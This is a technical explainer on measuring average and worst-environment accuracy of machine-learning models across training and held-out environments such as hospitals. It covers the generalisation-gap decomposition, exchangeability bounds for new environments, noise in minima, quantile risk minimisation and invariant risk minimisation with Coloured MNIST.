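# Comparing average and worst-environment accuracy in training and held-out environments

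## What the comparison measures and how it is plotted

A machine-learning model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays is trained on images from some hospitals and then used at others. Hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and the habits of the doctors who write the diagnoses, so the model may do well on new patients at the training hospitals and badly elsewhere. To check for this, researchers keep a few hospitals out of training and measure accuracy at each hospital separately. They then compare the average and lowest accuracy among the training hospitals with the average and lowest among the held-out hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. The same check can be used for wildlife cameras, satellite images of different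 regions and comments that mention different groups of people.

The four numbers and the small plot are easy to produce but harder to interpret, partly because papers use "training accuracy" for two different measurements, and partly because the held-out accuracies come from different hospitals than the training accuracies.

### Environments and three kinds of accuracy

An environment is a source of data with its own distribution of inputs and labels, such as one hospital. It is also called a "domain", or a "group" when it is a subset of a single dataset. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) writes the distribution of inputs in environment *e* as p(x | e) and the relation between inputs and labels as p(y | x, e). If x is an image and y is a diagnosis, two hospitals can differ in either or both. An older scanner makes the images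 look different, and stricter criteria for pneumonia can give the same image a different label.

A training environment supplies data that the model learns from. A held-out environment supplies no data for training the model or for choosing between versions of it. The second condition is easy to break. If a team trains twenty versions and keeps the one that scores best at hospital P, then hospital P is no longer held out, even though no version trained on its patients. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls this "oracle" selection and does not accept it as a valid way to benchmark methods.

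With this in place there are three accuracies to measure:

- accuracy on fitted examples, the very images the model trained on;
- accuracy on fresh examples, new images from the training hospitals;
- accuracy in held-out hospitals.

Papers compare any two of these as "train" and "test", so the meaning of a ten-point "generalisation gap" depends on which two are compared. An ordinary machine-learning experiment compares fitted with fresh examples. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* compares fitted examples with left-out hospitals. A simple model there for predicting deaths was 70.8% accurate on the 1,782 patients it was fitted to and 70.0% accurate on four hospitals, each left out of the fitting in turn. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares fresh examples with left-out sources, for classifiers that detect malicious prompts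 to language models.

Getting all three figures requires two splits of the data. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) describes this procedure for federated learning, in which many users' devices ("clients") train one shared model without pooling their data. The experimenter first sets aside some clients entirely, then some of the data within each remaining client, say 20% in each case. Both splits are needed to separate the accuracy lost on new data from the accuracy lost on new clients.

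### The four summary figures and the two gaps

Write $a_e$ for the accuracy in environment $e$, the share of its test examples that the model labels correctly. For a set $E$ of environments,

$$\text{average}(E)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}a_e ,\qquad \text{worst}(E)=\min_{e\in E}a_e .$$

Computing both for the training environments $T$ (on fresh examples) and for the held-out environments $H$ gives the four summary figures. The gaps are differences between averages:

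$$\text{within-environment gap}=\text{average}_{\text{fitted}}(T)-\text{average}_{\text{fresh}}(T)$$

$$\text{between-environment gap}=\text{average}_{\text{fresh}}(T)-\text{average}(H)$$

The two gaps add up to the total accuracy gap between the examples the model was trained on and held-out environments. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the same decomposition, with expected losses instead of accuracies, and calls the two parts the out-of-sample gap and the participation gap.

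Here is an invented example. Hospitals A, B, C and D supply the training data; hospitals P, Q and R stay out.

| | Fitted examples (A, B, C, D) | Fresh examples (A, B, C, D) | Held-out hospitals (P, Q, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in each hospital | 99, 99, 98, 99% | 94, 92, 90, 88% | 90, 85, 64% |
| Average | 98.75% | 91% | 79.7% |
| Worst | 98% | 88% | 64% |

The within-environment gap is 7.75 points and the between-environment gap is 11.3. Comparing only 98.75% with 79.7% gives a drop of 19 points, but hides that about eight of them already arise among new patients at the same four hospitals. Between environments, the minimum falls from 88% to 64%, much further than the average. Hospital R accounts for most of the fall in both. Without it, the held-out average would be 87.5% and the minimum 85%.

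Differences between minima need more careful interpretation than differences between averages, because the lowest hospital can change. Hospital C has the lowest accuracy on fitted examples, at 98%, while hospital D has the lowest on fresh examples, at 88%. The minimum drops by ten points, but no hospital's accuracy drops by that amount. C's drops by eight points and D's by eleven.

The average also depends on how the hospitals are weighted, which papers do not always state. The formula above weights them equally. If P, Q and R supply 5,000, 4,500 and 500 images and the experimenter pools them, accuracy is 86.5%, almost seven points higher, because only 5% of the images come from R. Both methods are valid, since pooling measures accuracy for the average patient and equal weighting for the average hospital, but a pooled figure is not comparable with an equally weighted one.

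The minimum is noisy when environments are small. If R's 64% rests on 25 images, its standard error is about ten percentage points; with 2,500 images it would be about one. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports this problem with wildlife photographs, where some camera locations have only a handful of test images and one mistake can decide the worst-location figure. For that dataset, the paper replaces the minimum with an average over locations with at least 50 images. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of real-world shifts, uses the 10th percentile of per-user accuracy for product reviews by thousands of users. The minimum also depends on the number of environments. Adding one can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so the worst of forty held-out hospitals will tend to look worse than the worst of four training hospitals even if the model has not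 changed.

When results come from repeated runs, worst-environment accuracy also depends on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging over runs. Suppose accuracy at two hospitals is 60% and 80% in one run, and 80% and 60% in the next. Taking the minimum in each run and then averaging gives 60%, while averaging each hospital's accuracy over the runs and then taking the minimum gives 70%. *Rank2Replace* (2026), a method for making image classifiers more robust, states that it takes the minimum first.

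Average and worst-environment accuracy correspond to different aims, so both are worth reporting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes low error on average over a distribution of environments from low error in the worst of them. A model can have low average error and still fail in a large share of environments. Slavutsky and Blei want good average performance in new environments, while Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, define the goal as the smallest possible error in the worst environment, including environments that nobody has sampled. Which aim is right depends on the use. The average may matter to a company that sells the pneumonia model to two hundred hospitals, but it does not matter to the patients at hospital R.

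### New environments and new proportions of known groups

Deployment can differ from training in two ways that call for different readings of the worst figure. The model may go to hospitals P, Q and R, which it has never met. Or it may stay with A, B, C and D while the mix of patients changes. Koh and colleagues describe both with one formula, in which the data are a mixture of environments,

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_e q_e^{\text{train}}P_e ,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_e q_e^{\text{test}}P_e .$$

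Testing can involve new environments, all of which had zero weight in training, or new proportions, where every test environment also occurs in training and only the weights change.

In the second case, the worst environment's accuracy on fresh examples is a lower bound on overall accuracy. If hospital D grows until it sends 70% of the patients and the other three send 10% each, overall accuracy falls from 91% to 89.2%. Apart from sampling error, no mixture of the four can bring it below D's 88%, as long as the hospitals themselves don't change. Accuracy at a new hospital can fall below that bound, as R's 64% does. Some problems combine both cases, such as satellite images from known regions in later years.

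One paper can use the same label for both cases. *Rank2Replace* reports "worst-group accuracy" on four image datasets. The groups are combinations of class and setting in three of the datasets and two held-out environments in the fourth. The paper averages the four datasets with equal weight, so its overall worst-group figure mixes the lowest accuracy among known groups with the lower accuracy from a sample of two unseen environments.

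### Three layouts

Each model's averages are plotted as one point. The horizontal axis shows average accuracy on fresh examples from the training environments, which many papers call in-distribution accuracy. The vertical axis shows average accuracy in the held-out environments, or out-of-distribution accuracy. The invented model's averages are at (91, 79.7), and a second point at (88, 64) shows its minima. The plot becomes useful when a researcher adds dozens of other models.

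The plot can also show one point per training checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. The axes are the same, and the path of the points shows whether held-out accuracy keeps rising with accuracy on fresh examples, levels off or falls. Neighbouring points come from nearly the same model, so fifty checkpoints amount to far fewer than fifty independent pieces of evidence. If the researcher then picks the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy, the held-out hospitals no longer count as held out, because the researcher has used their data to choose the model.

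Plotting one point per environment shows what the averages leave out, but each point needs two coordinates. On a plot of fitted against fresh accuracy, hospitals A to D sit at (99, 94), (99, 92), (98, 90) and (99, 88). Hospital R has only one coordinate, and it is a different hospital, so nothing pairs it with any of A to D. Sorting the training and held-out hospitals by fresh accuracy and matching best with best would give (94, 90), (92, 85) and (90, 64), with D left over. The steep rising line through these points would come purely from the sorting. An accurate plot for a single model has two columns of dots, with training hospitals on the left, held-out hospitals on the right, and a mark at each average.

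### Leave-one-environment-out

Leave-one-environment-out testing lets a researcher compare accuracy on each hospital with and without its data in training. The researcher trains on B, C and D and tests on A, then trains on A, C and D and tests on B, and so on until each hospital has been left out once. Medical statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation. The researcher can then plot each hospital's left-out accuracy against accuracy on fresh examples from the same hospital when its data were part of training.

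Fomin did this with datasets of prompts as the environments. Six of them came with an official test split, and so have both figures:

| Dataset | Fresh examples, dataset in training | Whole dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
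| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |

The averages are 94.5% and 80.6%. The minima, 80.2% and 69.1%, are eleven points apart, but they come from different datasets, and the largest loss on a single dataset is more than twice that. Pairing the figures by dataset shows this loss. It also largely addresses the concern that the left-out data were simply harder, since both figures in a row describe the same source, though Fomin computed them on different samples from it. The small gap for deepset deserves little weight because the fresh figure is based on 116 prompts and its standard error, nearly four points, is larger than the gap.

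With this pairing, the figures no longer belong to one model. Each row compares a classifier trained on the dataset with another that was not, and the six left-out figures come from six different classifiers. Leave-one-environment-out therefore tests the training method, and Hwang and colleagues stress that the models from the separate rounds serve only to choose between such methods. After the rounds, the developer usually trains a final model on all the environments, and this is the model people use. Because it was trained on data from every available hospital, no hospital remains in which to test it.

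Leaving out whole sources during cross-validation can still give a fair forecast of the final model's performance. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, using heart recordings from five sources. They set one source aside, estimated performance from the other four in two ways, trained a final model on all four, and compared the estimates with its performance on the fifth. Their measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, averaged over diagnoses. Random splitting, which mixes all four sources in every fold, overestimated one neural network's AUC by 0.112 on average, while leaving out whole sources underestimated it by 0.006. For a second network, random splitting overestimated AUC by 0.040 and leaving out whole sources underestimated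 it by 0.030.

We would expect a slight underestimate, because each round trains on one source fewer than the final model. The method's greater weakness is how much its error varies. For the first network, the error of the leave-source-out estimate had a standard deviation of 0.137, somewhat more than for random splitting, though there were only five trials. The estimate is about right on average over many hospitals but can be well off for a single new hospital.

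### Reading the plot at first sight

When both axes use the same scale, a point on the diagonal means equal accuracy on both, which suggests that what the model learned carries over. A point's vertical distance below the diagonal is the drop in accuracy, and its meaning depends on the axes. A drop from fitted to fresh examples suggests that the model has memorised particular patients, while a drop from fresh examples to held-out hospitals suggests that it relies on something particular to the training hospitals. Points can also lie above the diagonal, because some hospitals are easier than others. For example, the invented model scores 90% on hospital P, which was not in its training data, and 88% on hospital D.

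The gap between training and held-out accuracy can also overstate the harm done by the change of place. Koh and colleagues give the example of counting wheat heads in photographs, which is harder where the wheat grows densely. If the held-out fields are the dense ones, accuracy there would be lower even for a model trained on them.

A wide spread among held-out environments suggests that the average is a poor forecast for any one of them. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* reports scores from 0.049 to 0.140, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, when each of seven hospitals is left out in turn. All seven are in one Chinese province and follow the same surveillance protocol. The average can also look good when the model does badly in one environment. If the invented model scores 91% at nine held-out hospitals and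 64% at a tenth, its average is 88.3%. That is less than three points below its 91% on fresh examples, but the minimum is 24 points below the average.

When a point falls far below the diagonal, most researchers suspect a shortcut, also called a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training environments but not reliably elsewhere. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that their COVID-19 models had high accuracy on X-rays from sources seen in training and poor accuracy on X-rays from unseen sources. They traced the difference to features such as the make of X-ray machine or the patient's position. Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits deliberately tinted to create such a feature.

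Ordinary training offers no protection. It goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and picks the model $f$ with the lowest average loss $\ell$ over all $n$ pooled training examples:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

The formula doesn't include which hospital an image came from, and it gives no more weight to a shadow on the lung than to the mark of a particular scanner. If the sicker patients at hospitals A to D were scanned on one type of machine, the model can lower its loss by using that machine's mark as a shortcut. The shortcut works just as well on fresh patients from A to D, so accuracy on fresh examples can stay high, and the between-environment gap is a better way to detect the problem. A gap alone does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. Hospital R may have blurrier images, or its doctors may apply different criteria, as in the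 case Slavutsky and Blei consider, so that the predictions of a model that reads the lungs well still differ from the labels.

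## What accuracy on a few environments implies about a new one

The pneumonia model's accuracy at hospitals P, Q and R matters mostly as a guide to the next hospital that uses it. The invented model scored 90%, 85% and 64% there. The chance that it scores below 64% at a fourth hospital has an exact upper limit, which follows from three premises:

- The new hospital comes from the same source as P, Q and R. Precisely, the hospitals are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.
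- P, Q and R played no part in training the model or in choosing between versions of it.
- Each test set is large enough for the measured accuracy to be close to the true one.

### The chance that the next environment is the worst

Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the accuracies at $n$ held-out hospitals and $a_{n+1}$ the accuracy at the new one. The developer fixed the model before using data from any of them, so the $n+1$ accuracies are exchangeable too. Each is as likely as any other to be the lowest, and at most one can be lower than all the rest. The $n+1$ equal probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, which gives

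$$P\big(a_{n+1}<\min(a_1,\dots,a_n)\big)\le\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With three held-out hospitals, the limit is 25%. Lowering it to 5% takes 19 hospitals, and lowering it to 1% takes 99. By the same counting, the new accuracy falls below the $k$-th lowest with probability at most $k/(n+1)$. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) builds prediction intervals for new environments on this kind of ranking. The paper treats an environment and its sample size as one exchangeable unit, which shows what happens when the third premise fails. If the test sets are small, the limit still holds for the accuracy the next hospital would show on a similarly small test set, but not necessarily for its true accuracy.

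The limit applies to a single new hospital and does not restrict how far below 64% the accuracy may fall. If a company sells the model to $M$ new hospitals, the chance that one of them has the lowest accuracy among all $n+M$ hospitals is $M/(n+M)$, ignoring ties. With three held-out hospitals and 200 new ones, that chance is 98.5%.

The 25% is also an average over all the sets of three hospitals that the researcher might have held out. If hospitals are independent draws, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three come from the half with higher accuracy, in which case more than half of all hospitals lie below the observed minimum. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of hospitals lie below the observed minimum, a researcher needs 59 held-out hospitals, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05.

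In practice, the first premise is the hardest to meet. Hospitals, for example, are rarely independent because they share funders and service providers, as Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) note in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*. They propose picking 100 US hospitals at random, training a model on their data and then deploying it at all US hospitals. If the researcher holds out some of the 100, random selection makes these exchangeable with the hospitals that were not picked, whatever they share. Hospitals that volunteer their data may not be exchangeable with the rest, and even random selection does not account for a hospital that buys new scanners next year. Some new environments also differ in kind from the earlier ones. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) gives the example of a model that adds three-digit binary numbers without error and may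 still fail on four-digit ones.

### Why training environments cannot stand in for held-out ones

The model's accuracy was also measured at the four training hospitals, A to D, where the lowest was 88%. These four accuracies and the next hospital's are not exchangeable, because the developer built the model from the data of hospitals A to D, and swapping one of them for the new hospital would have produced a different model. We therefore can't conclude from the four accuracies that the next hospital's falls below 88% with probability at most 1/5.

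Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model recognises the marks of each training hospital's scanners, and scores 95% on fresh examples from all of those hospitals and 60% everywhere else. Its accuracy at the next hospital is then certain to be below the training minimum, whether it trained on four hospitals or forty. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) expresses this as a bound on the error in a new environment, with one term for the error in the training environments and another for the distance between them and the new one. Ordinary training lowers only the first term, and nobody can calculate the second without data from the new environment.

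The guarantee weakens similarly if a team uses the held-out hospitals to choose between versions of a model. With $K$ versions, the limit rises to $K/(n+1)$. This is 10% for two versions and 19 hospitals, but for twenty versions and three hospitals it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

Leave-one-environment-out testing also needs a correction, because it never tests the final model. For predictions of a numerical quantity, Duchi and colleagues get a valid interval by taking the range from the lowest to the highest prediction of all the leave-one-out models and widening it by a high quantile of their errors. A less conservative version that didn't use the minimum and maximum fell short of the target coverage in their experiments. Leaving one out still tended to give narrower intervals than a single split when there were few environments, because it uses nearly all of them.

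Training environments can also support a guarantee about a new one if there are enough of them for the model's flexibility. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) measures that flexibility with a "domain shattering dimension", which depends on the set of candidate models and the family of possible environments. It derives nearly matching upper and lower limits on how many randomly sampled environments are needed. A neural network that can learn every hospital's scanner marks is so flexible in this sense that four hospitals are far too few. *Rural Readiness* (2026) extends the approach to benchmarks. If even the worst benchmark model does well in most of the observed environments, it should do well in a new one from the same source.

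### What the average, a quantile and the minimum estimate

The held-out average estimates the expected accuracy at a randomly drawn hospital, but three hospitals give only a rough estimate. Their accuracies of 90%, 85% and 64% have a standard deviation of 13.8 points, so the standard error of their average is eight points, and a conventional 95% interval runs from 45% to beyond 100%. Collecting more X-rays from the same three hospitals would hardly narrow this interval.

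The 11-point between-environment gap is uncertain for the same reason. Suppose the model did no better at its training hospitals than elsewhere, and the researcher picked the three held-out hospitals at random from the seven. Three of the 35 possible choices would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, so a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

A quantile is more useful to someone who wants to know what most hospitals can expect. The tenth percentile, for example, is the accuracy that 90% of hospitals reach. The lowest accuracy in a sample of $n$ hospitals is best read as a rough estimate of a low quantile, since on average about $1/(n+1)$ of all hospitals fall below it. The lowest of three hospitals is therefore near the 25th percentile, and the lowest of 19 is near the fifth. Eastwood and colleagues note that optimising for the true minimum over every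 hospital that could exist is impossible without restrictions on how environments may differ.

They propose quantile risk minimisation instead. Write $R^e(f)$ for the expected loss, or risk, of model $f$ in environment $e$, and $Q$ for the distribution from which environments come. The method looks for the model with the smallest threshold $t$ that its loss stays under in a share $\alpha$ of environments:

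$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{e\sim Q}\big(R^e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha .$$

Setting $\alpha=0.5$ targets the median environment, while $\alpha=1$ targets the worst. Since $Q$ is unknown, the algorithm smooths the losses in the training environments into a curve and minimises the curve's $\alpha$-quantile. Without smoothing, the estimate would rule out any new environment worse than the worst training environment.

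Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on wildlife photographs, with 243 cameras for training and 48 held out. These are some of the losses at the held-out cameras, where lower is better:

| Training method | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Quantile, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| Quantile, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
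| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Quantile training with α = 0.75 does better than ordinary training on mean loss but worse on the highest loss. The lower mean is odd, because that is what ordinary training is meant to minimise. One explanation from Eastwood and colleagues is that the held-out environments in this benchmark tend to be harder than the training ones, which would violate the first premise.

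On a second dataset, which consists of molecules, ordinary training had the lowest mean loss (0.051, against 0.053 for α = 0.99), but its highest loss was more than twice that of α = 0.99 (16.04 against 7.16). This comparison deserves less weight because the environments contain an average of 3.6 molecules each, so the highest loss can depend on a single molecule. Eastwood and colleagues consider it impossible to compare quantiles meaningfully on image benchmarks with only four or six environments.

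### Environments as a sample

Treating environments as random draws goes back to *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011), which considers how to label a new dataset given labelled ones from similar distributions. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017), a fuller treatment, assumes a probability distribution over environments. An environment is drawn from this distribution, and examples are then drawn from that environment. Both the inputs and their relation to the labels may vary between environments.

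There are two sample sizes: the number of environments, $m$, and the number of examples in each, $n$. More X-rays from hospital A improve the accuracy estimate for that hospital, but a better estimate of how much accuracy varies between hospitals requires data from more hospitals.

A bound from November 2026 gives the two sample sizes separate terms. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, limit the difference between a model's expected loss in a new environment and its average loss on the examples it was fitted to. With probability at least $1-3\delta$,

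$$\text{gap}\ \le\ 2\hat{\mathcal R}_{\text{env}}+\frac{2q}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat{\mathcal R}_i+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{m\,\mathrm{Inv}^2K}}\right).$$

Rademacher complexity, $\hat{\mathcal R}$, measures how well a set of models can match random coin flips. A set that can match any flips can also fit accidental patterns. The first term uses one flip per environment, and the second uses one flip per example. The constant $q$ describes how sharply the loss reacts to a change in the prediction. The third term accounts for chance in the choice of examples, and the fourth for chance in the choice of environments. In the fourth term, $\mathrm{Inv}$ grows as the environments become more alike in the model's internal representation, and $K$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the space of representations.

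With unlimited X-rays from three hospitals, the third term vanishes but the fourth is unchanged. Halving the fourth takes four times as many hospitals. An earlier bound by Gouk and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues quote, has a chance term that depends only on the product $mn$, so extra X-rays and extra hospitals appear to have the same effect on it. However, the new bound assumes that all environments share one rule for assigning labels, which excludes hospitals with different criteria for pneumonia.

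Wang and colleagues also tested whether more training environments shrink the gap. They used three image collections, each with four environments, such as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each target environment, they trained a standard image network on one, two or three of the others as sources. In a fourth setting, they used all three and added three more sources, made by blending the image styles of pairs. In most cases the gap shrank as they added sources. The exceptions were photographs, where the results fluctuated randomly, and clip art, where the number of sources made less difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that photographs may closely resemble one of the sources and that the sources may cover clip art poorly, but they did not test either explanation.

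The experiment supports the bound less than it appears to. Blends of three known styles are not independent draws, so going from three sources to six does not test the effect of $m$ in the formula. Adding sources also tends to add images. The three styles other than photographs contain 8,321 images in total, and none contains more than 3,929.

Another problem is how Wang and colleagues define the gap. They subtract the training error on fitted examples from the error in the target environment, so their gap is the sum of the within-environment and between-environment gaps. This sum can shrink even when target error does not fall. If training error rises from 1% to 6% because three styles are harder to memorise than one, while target error stays at 21%, the gap falls from 20 points to 15. Measuring accuracy on fresh examples from the source environments would have separated the two gaps.

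### A shared mechanism as the rival premise

Another line of work does without the assumption that environments are random draws. It assumes that something about the problem stays the same everywhere, such as the way pneumonia shows on a lung, while scanners and patients vary. A model that uses only the stable part should work at any hospital, however unusual. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) turns this premise into a training method. It looks for features $\Phi$ for which one classifier $\beta$ is the best choice in every training environment at once:

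$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{e\in T}R^e(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta\in\arg\min_{\beta'}R^e(\Phi,\beta')\ \text{ for every } e\in T.$$

A scanner mark that predicts pneumonia strongly at hospital A and weakly at hospital B should fail this condition, because the best classifier would differ between the two hospitals.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training environments, such as hospitals, invariant risk minimization needs under a simple model of the data. Each example has some stable features and $d$ features whose relation to the label changes between environments, and each environment has unlimited data. When everything is linear, the method finds the best stable model if there are more than $d$ training environments, barring degenerate cases. With $d$ or fewer, it can instead use a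 combination of the changing features that is equally reliable in every training environment. Finding such a combination means solving one equation per environment with $d$ adjustable weights, which is generally possible as long as there are no more equations than weights. A new hospital adds an equation that the chosen weights would satisfy only by coincidence.

With ten changing features, four hospitals are too few and eleven are enough. Below the threshold, the model that uses the shortcut has lower error in the training environments than the stable model, so choosing between them by training accuracy gives the wrong one.

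The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that matches the stable one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model in any environment far enough from the training environments. If the relation between the changing features and the label reverses strongly enough in such an environment, the model gets nearly every example wrong.

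The evidence on whether a few training environments are enough is mixed. The theory in *Invariant Risk Minimization* requires a number of environments that grows with the number of parameters in the feature map. The paper calls this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in its experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a small example in which two environments determine the stable predictors, but the practical version of the method still fails to find them. Adding environments can also do harm. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) shows that demanding invariance across more environments leaves fewer features to predict from. In its experiment with a fixed training budget, held-out accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of training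 environments increased.

The premise can also be false. If hospitals diagnose by different criteria, then in general no set of image features has the same relation to the label at every hospital. Slavutsky and Blei handle this case by modeling each hospital's effect on the label as a random draw from a common distribution and averaging over that distribution when predicting for a new hospital.

Which hospitals to hold out depends on the premise. To estimate the model's accuracy at a typical customer, the researcher should hold out a random sample of hospitals. To test whether the model relies on a stable mechanism, it is better to hold out the hospitals least like the training ones, such as one with a different make of scanner. The $1/(n+1)$ limit does not apply to hospitals chosen this way, and the model's average accuracy on them is probably lower than it would be at a typical customer.

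### Chance error in the minimum

Chance affects the minimum differently from the average. Errors in single hospitals partly cancel in an average, but the minimum picks out whichever hospital had the worst luck. Suppose the true accuracy is exactly 80% everywhere. The expected minimum then depends only on the number of environments and the size of their test sets:

| Environments | 100 examples each | 2,000 examples each |
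|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.8% | 79.1% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 78.6% |
| 40 | 71.0% | 78.0% |

Even if a model worked equally well at every hospital, its measured worst-environment accuracy would drop by almost five points on average, from 78.6% in ten large training hospitals to 73.7% in ten small held-out ones. With four large training hospitals and forty small held-out ones, the apparent drop would be eight points.

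Larger test sets remove this noise, but when hospitals truly differ, the lowest accuracy still tends to be lower in a group with more hospitals. If true accuracies are normally distributed with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of five percentage points, the expected minimum is 74.9% for four hospitals and 69.2% for forty.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same inflation in other measures of how far accuracy varies between groups. They divided 5,000 simulated people into five to 150 groups. Every measure they tried, including the difference between the best and worst group, overstated the true differences, and did so more as the number of groups grew. The observed variance between groups exceeds the true variance, on average, by exactly the mean of the squared standard errors, so subtracting that mean corrects the overstatement.

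The bootstrap, the usual way to get an interval, redraws each group's examples at random many times and recalculates the measure each time. This adds a second layer of noise to the one already in the data. When all groups in the simulation were equally accurate, 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance contained the true value in none of 1,000 trials. After Lum and colleagues subtracted both layers of noise, the intervals contained it in 93% to 99.7% of trials, depending on the scenario. On census data, a model for predicting income seemed to find high earners at clearly different rates across age and racial groups before the correction, but the corrected intervals did not rule out a difference of zero.

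### Making the minimum more reliable

The simplest remedy is to use the same number of test examples in every environment and compare equal numbers of training and held-out environments. For the invented model, the minimum accuracy over each possible set of three of its four training hospitals is 90% once and 88% three times, an average of 88.5%. This is the figure to compare with the held-out 64%, though here it is close to the 88% minimum over all four training hospitals.

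A confidence interval shows how much of a low minimum could be noise. If hospitals P, Q and R have 100 test images each, intervals with about 95% joint confidence put R's accuracy between roughly 52% and 76%, and P's and Q's above 76%. R is very probably the worst of the three, though its accuracy is uncertain by more than ten points either way. These intervals describe one trained model, and retraining it with another random seed would change the figures.

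Shrinkage pulls each measured accuracy towards the average, most strongly when the test set is small. Suppose hospitals P, Q and R have only 25 images each. The observed variance between them is 190 squared points. Sampling noise accounts for about 60 of that, which leaves 130 for real differences. R's own sampling variance is 92, so shrinkage keeps 130/(130 + 92), or 59%, of R's distance from the average, and the estimate for R rises from 64% to about 70%. With 2,500 images, the estimate would barely change. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) proposes a related method that uses information from reference groups, and a test of whether a small group's score could be due to sampling chance. Shrinkage depends on the hospitals coming from a common source. If R is unlike any other hospital, pulling its estimate towards the average hides the failure the researcher was looking for.

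The most direct remedy is to measure accuracy in the worst-scoring environment again on new data. If the model's true accuracy is 80% at all ten hospitals, the one that scored lowest will on average score 80% the second time. The two measurements also bracket the true minimum on average. The first tends to be too low, because the lowest score is partly due to bad luck. The second is an unbiased estimate for the selected hospital, where true accuracy is at least as high as the true minimum. If no new data are available, the researcher can split each test set beforehand, using one half to find the worst hospital and the other to measure accuracy there.

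## Experiments in which the misleading feature is known

When a pneumonia model does badly at hospital R, a shortcut is only one of several possible explanations. Some researchers avoid this problem by adding the shortcut to the data themselves. They then know how a model that uses it will score in every environment, and can check whether a model that ignores it has higher average and worst-environment accuracy. In the best-known of these experiments, the model that uses the shortcut scores higher on both measures in the training environments.

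### Coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* introduced Coloured MNIST, which turns a standard collection of handwritten digits into a problem with two classes:

1. Digits 0 to 4 form one class and digits 5 to 9 the other.
2. The experimenter swaps the label of a random 25% of the images, so even someone who reads every digit correctly is right only 75% of the time.
3. The experimenter colours each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the final label in 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the held-out environment.

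The accuracy of a model that uses only colour, or only shape, follows directly:

| Model | Training, 90% agreement | Training, 80% agreement | Training average | Training worst | Held out, 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 85% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The colour model beats the shape model by ten points on the training average and five on the training minimum, but trails it by 65 points in the held-out environment. These accuracies are measured on fresh examples, so the gap is not caused by overfitting and collecting more images would not change it. Combining colour and shape could not raise the training average above 85%. Colour is right more often when the two disagree, so the best policy in training is always to follow colour.

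A neural network trained in the ordinary way behaves much like the colour model, with 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the held-out one. Part of the 87.4% must come from memorising training examples, since no rule exceeds 85% on fresh examples. A network given the digits in grey scored 73.5% in the training environments and 73.0% in the held-out one. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that work equally well in both training environments, scored 70.8% and 66.9%.

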